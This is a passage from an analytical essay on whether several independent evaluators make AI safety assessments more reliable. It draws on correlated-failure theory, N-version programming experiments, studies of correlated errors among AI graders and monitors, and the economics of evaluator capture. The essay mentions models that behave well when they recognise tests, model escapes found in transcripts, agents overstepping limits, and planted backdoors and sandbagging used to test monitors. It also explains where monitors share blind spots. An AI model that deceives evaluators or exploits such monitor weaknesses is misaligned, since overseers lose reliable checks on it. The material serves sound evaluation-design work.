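Adding pumps shrinks only the second term. If p is 10% and β is 20%, the chance of total failure is 10% with one pump, 2.6% with two and 2.05% with three, and it never falls below 2% however many are added.

For AI evaluators, the shared cause of error might be a faulty grader, incomplete logs or a testing platform such as Irregular's. If the grader is the main source of error, hiring a third evaluator that uses the same one would waste money. The developer would do better to have one existing evaluator change graders.

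Engineers can estimate β from records of past equipment failures, but very few failures of AI evaluators have been recorded, so any value of β for them is a guess. The model also assumes that a shared cause makes every check fail. That is realistic for a broken grader, but not for a subtle hazard that most evaluators would miss and a few would find.

### Hazards that are hard for everyone

Evaluators may fail together even if they share no tools and never communicate. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why this happens to programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Its model centers on the proportion of programs that would fail on a particular input, which later researchers called the input's difficulty. For evaluators, the difficulty of a hazard (θ) is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator would miss it.

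If two evaluators work in complete isolation, the chance that both miss a hazard of difficulty θ is θ². But nobody knows beforehand which hazards a model has, so the overall chance of a joint miss is the average of θ² across all hazards. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance:

P(both miss) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance that both evaluators would miss a hazard if their errors were independent. Since a variance can't be negative, two isolated evaluators from the same population never do better on average than evaluators with independent errors, and they do equally well only if every hazard is equally difficult. This is because a hazard that one evaluator misses is probably a hard one, so the other is likely to miss it too.

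In the following invented example, 10% of hazards are much harder to find than the rest.

| Hazards | Share of all hazards | Missed by each evaluator | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67.2% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each evaluator catches 90% of hazards, but adding the second reduces the share missed only from 10% to 6.8%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss 1%. The correlation between their errors is 0.64, although neither evaluator has influenced the other. A third evaluator would reduce the share missed to 5.5%, and it would take twelve to reach 1%.

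Majority voting does even worse, because an evaluator that finds a hard hazard will usually be outvoted. A majority vote among three evaluators would miss 9.3% of hazards, hardly better than one evaluator alone, and a vote among five would miss 9.6%. If misses were independent, a vote among three would miss only 2.8%. Correlated misses therefore strengthen the case for letting any single alarm stop a release when the danger is severe.

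Eckhardt and Lee found similar effects in hypothetical examples that used majority voting. In one, a single program failed on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but when some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen. In another example, reliability peaked at seven programs and fell as more were added.

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same reasoning to methods of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to what evaluators do. They proved that using one method twice finds fewer faults than it would if the two uses were independent, unless every fault is equally hard to find. A developer that hires a second team to run the same kind of test as the first should likewise expect that team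 to add less than an independent check would.

They also distinguished between finding faults and making a program more reliable. A method can find many faults but barely improve reliability if those faults rarely cause failures. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't choose a second evaluator by how many problems it reports, since finding one way to make a model help with a biological weapon matters more than finding twenty ways to make it swear.

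### Evaluators that find different hazards hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result is pessimistic because it assumes that the same hazards are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller removed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They gave each method of writing programs its own set of difficulties, θ for one method and φ for the other, so the chance of a joint failure became:

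P(both fail) = (average θ) × (average φ) + covariance of θ and φ

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the two methods failed independently.

Suppose two evaluators have the same miss rates as before, but a different 10% of hazards is hard for each. They now miss only 0.36% of hazards together:

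| Hazards | Share of all hazards | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for neither | 80% | 2% × 2% = 0.04% |
| Hard only for the first | 10% | 82% × 2% = 1.64% |
| Hard only for the second | 10% | 2% × 82% = 1.64% |
| All | 100% | 0.36% |

That is about a third of the independent figure, and 19 times better than two evaluators that struggle with the same hazards.

A difference in method can make up for a large difference in skill. In the earlier example, two similar evaluators that each miss 10% of hazards miss 6.8% together. A second evaluator whose misses were independent of the first's could miss two-thirds of all hazards and still be as useful. So under an any-alarm rule, a newcomer with an unusual method may be a better second check than another established firm that works like the first.

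However, real methods are unlikely to complement each other this neatly. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the research and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Littlewood and Miller did find one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the review describes that case as rather contrived. A buyer should treat the 0.36% as a best case and expect both methods to miss some of the hardest hazards.

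Littlewood and Miller also showed how to divide checkers among a limited number of methods. If five equally good checkers must share three methods, a split of two, two and one gives more protection than putting three on one method. This result holds when any one checker can raise the alarm. Under majority voting, using different methods can make the system worse.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

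In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and compares their answers. Airbus used two versions to control the wing flaps and slats of its A310. Swedish railways used two versions around Gothenburg, and a disagreement between them turned the signals red, much like an any-alarm rule. Supporters argued that the technique could produce very reliable systems from moderately reliable programs, but this depended on the programs failing independently, which nobody had rigorously tested.

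Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use reference books but couldn't discuss the project with one another.

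Before the experiment began, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which researchers had earlier tested on several million cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

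Some programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program was therefore useless as a check on the Virginia program, yet the correlation between their failures was only about 0.59 because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other inputs. Correlation alone can be misleading when two evaluators have different miss rates, so a buyer should ask what share of the first one's misses the second would catch.

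The shared mistakes were often subtle. A program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but more than one student forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

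Majority voting still helped a great deal. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while groups of three failed on about 40. Designers who assumed the programs failed independently would have calculated about one. The 2001 review adds that some groups were less reliable than the best single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

### The objections and the reply

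Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes each objection and answers it.

The critics said that their experiment at UCLA had produced different results. Its six programs contained 82 faults before the acceptance tests, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, programs had failed together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. This reply is convincing, since programs that fail together undermine a voting system whatever the cause.

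Another objection was that better methods and more thorough testing would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one comparison might be unfair because the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson where extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. Testers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

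The critics also complained that the task was small and the programmers were students. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, and that the longer specification had dictated so much of the design that the programs had less room to differ. All the university experiments had used students. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet their program's failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

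The best evidence for Knight and Leveson is that other researchers confirmed their result. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut failures from about 6,000 to 200 per million, while independent failures would have left 108 at most. According to the reply, the programs came from a development method closely related to UCLA's, and the group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

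The objection about size still limits how far anyone can generalise. Knight and Leveson wrote that they did not know whether their result would extend to other programs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again, so more evidence may come soon.

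### What carries over to AI evaluators

Hiring separate organisations is not enough to make their errors independent. The programmers in Virginia and California worked about 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other, but their mistakes still coincided. AI evaluators are much less isolated because they recruit from the same small pool. Their misses may therefore be even more correlated than implied by Eckhardt and Lee's model, which assumes that teams work in complete isolation.

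The idea of difficulty also applies to AI evaluation. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them will be hard for any evaluator that relies on its behaviour to assess, so a second behavioural test may add little. An evaluator that studies the model's internal workings would be a better second check, even if it found fewer hazards overall.

How hard it is to find a hazard in an AI model depends partly on how much time and access the developer gives evaluators. If every evaluator has only five days, all of them will struggle to find a behaviour that takes weeks to appear. In the earlier example, adding a second evaluator reduced the share of missed hazards from 10% to 6.8%. Giving one evaluator enough time and access to reduce its misses on the hard hazards from 82% to 50% would achieve the same result. A developer with a limited budget should compare these options before hiring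 another evaluator.

Two evaluators can also miss the same hazard for different reasons, as the programs did. One might use prompts too weak to bring out a dangerous ability, while the other brings it out but its grader fails to recognise it. Checking whether the evaluators' methods share a flaw would not reveal this risk.

These numbers, however, do not apply to AI evaluators. The students' programs failed on about seven inputs in 10,000, but nobody knows how often AI evaluators miss hazards. The tenfold excess of joint failures comes from one task and one group of programmers. Knight and Leveson could also check answers against a trusted program, but no one has a complete list of the hazards in an advanced AI model.

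Unlike finished programs, evaluators can also learn from one another. If the first team publishes its methods, the second can concentrate on what those methods would miss, and joint misses could become rarer than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Keeping the teams apart prevents this. Boeing faced a similar trade-off with its 777. It decided against using several software versions because separate development would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. AI evaluators can get some of the benefits of both separation and communication by sharing their findings only after each has recorded its own.

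### Measuring the correlation

Comparing two evaluators by how far their findings overlap can be badly misleading. Suppose a model has 100 hazards and both evaluators struggle with the same hard ones. Each would find about 90, and 87 of those would be found by both. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Their simplest formula, which assumes independence, would put the total number of hazards at about 93 (90 × 90 ÷ 87). The evaluators have found 93 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed none, when they had missed seven.

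To avoid this mistake, someone has to know what the evaluators should find. One solution is for an organisation that neither evaluator controls to plant faults. It could train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase, or to underperform on biology questions. To test monitors, it could insert records of harmful behaviour into the logs they read. The evaluators would know that the exercise included planted faults, but not which ones or how many.

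Suppose two evaluators each search for 100 planted faults, with these results:

| | Second evaluator finds it | Second evaluator misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator finds it | 84 | 6 |
| First evaluator misses it | 6 | 4 |

Each of the two evaluators missed 10 of the 100 faults, and both missed the same 4, so the estimated correlation between their misses is 0.33 ((0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09). If their misses were independent, four or more joint misses would occur less than 1% of the time, so the evaluators are almost certainly correlated. But the strength of the correlation is very uncertain, because the second evaluator's miss rate on faults the first missed is estimated from only ten cases. It missed four of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

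Showing that joint misses are rare takes many more faults. To be 95% confident that two evaluators jointly miss fewer than 1% of planted faults, a tester would need 299 faults with no joint misses. Planting several hundred records in a monitor's logs is realistic, but training several hundred faulty models would be very expensive. In the 2001 review's stricter example, 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

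The planted faults also have to vary in difficulty. If a tester planted only ordinary hazards from the earlier example, each evaluator would miss 2% of them and both would miss 0.04%, as independence predicts. The test would not reveal the correlation, which comes from the hard hazards. Testers cannot plant a hazard that nobody has thought of, and such hazards are probably among the hardest to find, so tests that use planted faults will likely underestimate the correlation.

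Blind repeats give a baseline for judging how much a second organisation adds. The tester gives an evaluator the same model or set of logs again under a different name, preferably with different staff. In the earlier example, the evaluator would miss 6.8% of the planted faults both times. If the share missed by both the first evaluator and a second organisation is also 6.8%, the second organisation is no more useful than another attempt by the first, but if that share is only 0.4%, the second organisation is well worth hiring.

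Sorting the results by type of fault can help explain why two evaluators' errors are correlated. If they miss the same faults mainly because one type is hard for both, the developer needs an evaluator with a new method. If they also tend to miss the same faults among those of similar difficulty, the tester should look for something they share, such as a grader or a set of questions. Separating these explanations takes a lot of data, which is much easier to collect from automated monitors than from human teams, because a monitor can process thousands of planted records with no memory of earlier tests.

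## Correlated errors when AI models do the grading and monitoring

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade answers, read transcripts and flag harmful behaviour, so the correlation between two evaluators' errors depends partly on how similar their models are. Researchers can measure correlated errors much more easily in models than in human teams, because they can give hundreds of models the same thousands of questions.

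### Why AI models do the grading

AI models do the grading and monitoring mainly because there is too much material for people to review. When Anthropic searched for further escapes in August, Claude reviewed 9.2 million suspicious transcripts. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 380 years of working time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) add in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that people find it harder to spot models' mistakes as the models improve.

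An evaluator typically gives the grading model a question, an answer and a scoring guide, and asks it to grade the answer. An automated monitor works similarly, but it reads a record of an AI system's actions and decides whether to raise an alarm.

Two organisations can share a blind spot without any contact. They may use the same grading model, or two models that one company trained with similar data and methods. Even rival companies' models learn from much of the same public text.

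Some of the best grading models also come from the developers being assessed. Anthropic's search, for example, used Claude to look for evidence of misconduct by Claude.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards:

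| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

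Some of this agreement may come from how people write multiple-choice questions, since a strong model can rule out the obviously wrong options and still choose a tempting wrong one. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task with no tempting wrong options, and the ratings still tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

The leaderboard figures don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. That rate matters more for monitors, which either raise an alarm or don't, because two monitors that are both wrong about a transcript have necessarily made the same mistake.

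### Correcting for accuracy

Raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders are each right 90% of the time and are right or wrong together on 88% of questions. Two independent graders with that accuracy would match on 82%, so this pair's agreement is 6 points above chance out of a possible 18, a score of 0.33. Two weaker graders, each right 60% of the time, are right or wrong together on only 68% of questions. They also score 0.33, because their agreement is 16 points above the 52% expected by chance, out of a possible 48. When two graders are equally accurate, this score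 equals the correlation r used for human evaluators.

Goel and colleagues refined error consistency into a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as agreement because both models are wrong. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ, but their predictions are almost identical.

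For CAPA, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has k options, chance agreement is:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ (k − 1)

A CAPA of zero means the models agree as much as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a positive score means they agree more.

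Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Safety evaluators want the most accurate graders, but those are the most likely to share each other's mistakes.

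### Graders that favour similar models

*Self-preference* is an AI grader's tendency to score its own answers too highly. Evaluators often try to avoid it by having a different model grade the answers, but a similar model can have the same bias.

Shared mistakes are one reason an AI grader can overrate another model. Suppose a grader would get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a weaker model gets the same 20 wrong plus another 20. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of the questions they both miss, the grader will mark those 12 as correct and give the model 72% instead of 60%. When Kim and colleagues used leading models as graders, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

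Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One grader, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy.

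This bias would make a model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, which is the safer error, but it could hide a danger on a test of whether the model's answers are harmless. These experiments measured whether graders recognised correct answers, so the bias may not be equally strong when a grader looks for harm. An answer key would remove much of the bias, because the grader would no longer have to rely on its own knowledge.

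### Nine judges that count as about two

A common response to unreliable graders is to take the majority vote of a panel. The effective number of votes measures how much independent information the panel provides.

If n judges make independent errors, each with variance v, the average of their errors has variance v/n. If the average correlation between judges is r, the variance rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of m independent judges would have the same variance if:

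m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 therefore count as about two independent judges (9 ÷ 4.52 = 1.99). A hundred with the same correlation would count as 2.24, and adding more could never raise the count above 1/r, or 2.27.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

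The average correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8%. In a simulation of judges with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

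Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges, so ambiguous sentences are unlikely to explain all of the models' shared errors. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance. That test produced the correlation of 0.44.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) tested newer models and found even less independence. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91–93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. Five smaller models, each run with two prompts to make ten judges,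 had an error correlation of only 0.21 on a larger set of pairs, equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

The three leading models were also tested on 300 pairs from a dataset about safe responses, which is closer to an evaluator's work. They were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think safety judgements are more independent than others.

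The effective number of judges describes how precisely a panel's average vote measures something, so it doesn't mean that any two independent judges could replace the nine. It is also of little use for assessing an any-alarm rule, where the important figure is how often every judge misses the same problem.

### When every model fails

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that accounted for the correlation between every pair of AI models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%.

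Correlations between pairs don't determine this figure. Suppose three graders mark the same 100 answers. In both cases below, each grader is wrong on 20 answers and each pair is wrong together on 10, so the correlation between any two graders' errors is 0.375.

| | Every grader wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in common to all three | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
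| Mistakes in common only to pairs | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If every mistake is a missed danger, an any-alarm rule misses 10 dangers in the first case and none in the second. A majority vote misses 10 in the first case and 30 in the second, more than a single grader would miss. An evaluator should therefore count joint failures directly before choosing a decision rule.

Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A few errors in the answer key would also matter, because every model that solved those problems correctly would be marked wrong.

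The format of the questions made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice answers, the models never all missed the same question, perhaps because one of them could always guess correctly. When they had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a group of models look more reliable than it is. However, a panel of five AI models graded the written answers, so some of the 10 failures could be grading errors that the panel shared.

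### What made panels better

Researchers have tried several ways to improve a panel's results. The table includes experiments by Kohli, by Hossain and colleagues, and by Shu (2026). Shu's *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* reports an experiment in which seven models judged whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct.

| Change | Tested by | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the best judge from each of seven families | Kohli | 2.18 → 1.93 | – |
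| Ask the judges to reason step by step | Kohli | 2.18 → 1.94 | 72.0% → 69.2% |
| Give more accurate judges more weight | Kohli | – | 72.0% → 72.2% |
| Add five weaker models to six leading ones | Hossain and colleagues | 1.88 → 3.83 | 90.0% → 91.5% |
| Replace one of seven judges with a software test | Shu | No clear change | 82.4% → 84.3% |

Using different models is better than using the same one repeatedly. On one set of questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Two graders would be equivalent to 1.1 independent votes in the first case and 1.4 in the second. But choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee much independence. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family raised the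 average correlation to about 0.44, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Experiments with AI-written programs have had similar results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adapted Knight and Leveson's experiment by having AI agents write the programs. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures could be compared, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), combining different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt, but the best pair still didn't beat the best single model.

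Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading and smaller models. This low correlation is of limited use, since a weak judge's errors can differ simply because it makes many more of them. The mixed panel was more accurate than the six leading models, but the best three leading models were more accurate still, at 93.3%. On the safety dataset, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

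Shu replaced one judge's vote with a different kind of evidence, the result of running part of a software test. This can change the majority only if the vote was 4–3, and in those cases accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points. The effective number of votes barely changed because it averages over all cases, including the 84% where one vote made no difference. The test alone was right 87.6% of the time, so using it without the judges would have been more accurate. The comparison favors the test, however, because Shu counted code as correct if it passed the full version of the same test.

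The evidence a grader sees may matter more than which model it is. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three models checked whether a source document supported certain claims. Their balanced accuracy was 57–59% without the document and 78–80% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. Two organisations that both fail to give their graders the relevant document will probably share a blind spot, even if they use different models. In the Irregular incidents, network logs could have shown that a model had reached the internet even if a grader reading its transcript thought the model was still in a simulation.

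People appear to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimated that ten people would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate favours people because human opinion also defined the right answers. It would also miss any tendency of particular people to repeat the same mistakes, because Kohli drew the ten answers at random from the crowd's responses. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends using human review and rule-based checks alongside AI judges with different training histories. This seems sensible, although people can't read 9.2 million transcripts and would have to concentrate on a sample and on the cases where a miss would do the most harm.

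Changing how judges' votes are combined has helped very little. The most successful stable method that Kohli tested closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that giving less weight to judges with similar errors beat a simple majority. But Hossain and colleagues tried related methods on eight sets of factual claims, and none was more precise overall than a simple majority. Combining votes also can't reveal a danger that every judge misses.

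### From grading answers to monitoring agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering questions or grading short responses. Monitors may have to follow an agent through hours of work in which each step looks harmless, and their errors could be either more or less correlated than those of graders.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) studied a task closer to monitoring, using three AI models to judge whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. Three people labelled a random sample of 200 cases for comparison. The models generally agreed with the people about specific violations, such as reading files or using too many resources, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action in a long log. That suggests a weakness that many monitors share, but the study didn't measure how often the three models were wrong about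 the same cases.

Two monitors can also share a weakness that doesn't come from their models. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated quality check found no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, such as problems with confirming an order.

In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the check wrote 114 notes about problems with order confirmations or shopping carts. Its scoring guide had no category for these problems, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice", and the final check ignored its scores anyway. Replacing the model would not have fixed either fault. This evidence comes from one company's study of its own system, but two evaluators that copied the same scoring guide could easily have the same problem.

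Planted faults could show how correlated two organisations' monitors are, but the test would need many transcripts. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. A monitor that missed 2% of harmful transcripts would miss only four in 200, too few to show whether another monitor tends to miss the same ones. Even 5,000 harmful transcripts would provide only about 100 misses to compare.

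## Capture, and shopping for a favourable evaluator

Two evaluators can honestly overlook the same danger, but an evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with the developer may also play down a danger it finds, or avoid looking for it. Using several evaluators is supposed to make this less likely. But if the developer needs only one favourable report, each extra evaluator gives it another chance to get one.

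### Ways to win over an evaluator

Capture doesn't require a bribe. A second evaluator protects against some of the subtler routes much better than others:

| Route | What influences the evaluator | Does a second evaluator help? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees, free use of models, other business | Yes, if the developer has to win over each one separately |
| Careers | Better-paid jobs at the developer | Partly; both teams may want to work there |
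| Access | Early models, documents and interviews | Little; the developer controls access for both |
| Outlook | Shared assumptions about what is dangerous | No, if both come from the same circle |

Adding evaluators can make the access problem worse. METR would be hard to replace, so it can bargain with developers over what it sees and publishes. If five other organisations could do the same work, a developer could drop whichever asked for the most.

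Capture through a shared outlook is the easiest kind for the developer, because it doesn't have to offer the evaluator anything. Kalkar and colleagues describe the risk of an ideological "monoculture", since evaluators and developers' employees often share social networks and schools of thought about AI risk. They point out that forensic science had to develop safeguards against bias even though its examiners were skilled and well-meaning.

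Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider a regulator who may come to identify with an industry. Their remedy is a public hearing, where advocacy groups can challenge a proposed rule before it takes effect. The closest equivalent for AI would be a second evaluator from a different background, such as consumer protection or network security, whose staff don't want to work for an AI company. This evaluator might know less about language models, but it would be less likely to share the developer's assumptions.

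### The economics of a secret deal

Economists often model capture as a secret deal between a supervisor and the party it supervises, at the expense of whoever hired the supervisor. In Tirole (1986), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. For AI, the principal could be a government, the supervisor an evaluator and the agent a developer. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the agent wants hidden, and the two can agree to hide it. Tirole concluded that such coalitions may considerably reduce communication within an organisation and the effort supervisors make.

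The principal can prevent the deal by offering the evaluator more for reporting a finding than the developer can offer for silence. Suppose hiding a finding is worth $50 million to a developer. It can't simply hand over cash, so it offers a consulting contract, and the evaluator gains only 20 cents for every dollar the contract costs the developer. Silence is worth at most $10 million to the evaluator, so a slightly larger reward for reporting would keep it honest. Bans on side business and cooling-off periods make such favours harder to deliver. If they cut the evaluator's gain to 5 cents per dollar, a reward of just over $2.5 million would be enough.

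Rewarding evaluators for bad news would give them a reason to exaggerate. Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, whereas AI evaluations leave a lot of room for interpretation. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore forbid paying evaluators more for discovering more failures.

Collusion is easier to prevent when outsiders can verify the evidence. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, modelled a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort, and found that the possibility of collusion does not leave the principal worse off if the supervisor's report is "hard" (verifiable) information. This is a good reason to make evaluators keep complete transcripts.

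Transcripts are less useful if the evaluator never ran the test. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between misreporting a finding and taking a payment to stop monitoring. It finds that the principal can ignore payments to stop monitoring if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. AI evaluation is often expensive because an embedded assessment can occupy several specialists for months. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could save a lot of work by choosing easy tests, without writing anything false in its report.

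### Why two regulators may be harder to corrupt

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, asked whether splitting oversight could protect against capture, assuming that regulators may pursue their own interests. They found that dividing the tasks and the means of monitoring among regulators can limit each one's freedom to make deals with the firm, and that competition between regulators can make collusion easier to prevent.

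In an invented example, a developer will earn $100 million from a release if evaluators report no serious problem, $20 million if they report one, and nothing if they report two. A single evaluator that has found two problems could demand up to $100 million to hide both.

Suppose that two evaluators have each found one of the problems, and neither knows what the other has found. Hiding one problem is worth $80 million to the developer if the other evaluator has nothing to report, but only $20 million if the other evaluator reports a problem. An evaluator that wants to be certain of a deal can therefore ask for only $20 million. Ignoring the cost of disguising favours, rewards of just over $20 million each would keep both evaluators honest, for about $40 million in total instead of $100 million.

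This depends on the evaluators being cautious. Laffont and Martimort state that their result holds as long as regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. In the example, an evaluator willing to risk a refusal could demand $80 million, and would earn more on average by doing so if the other evaluator had more than a 25% chance of having found nothing. Caution makes sense when a rejected demand could lead to prosecution, but most favours in AI are too vague for anyone to reject or report. An evaluator can realise that a harsh report might lose it the next contract without anyone proposing a deal.

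The evaluators also have to act separately. If they have the same owner, or compare findings before they report, they can negotiate as one and demand the full $100 million. Requiring each evaluator to submit a sealed report before it sees the other's would help prevent this.

Separation has a drawback even when it works. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modelled two regulators acting one after the other. They left the firm with less profit from its private information than a single regulator did, but resource allocation was also less efficient.

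### One approval or all of them

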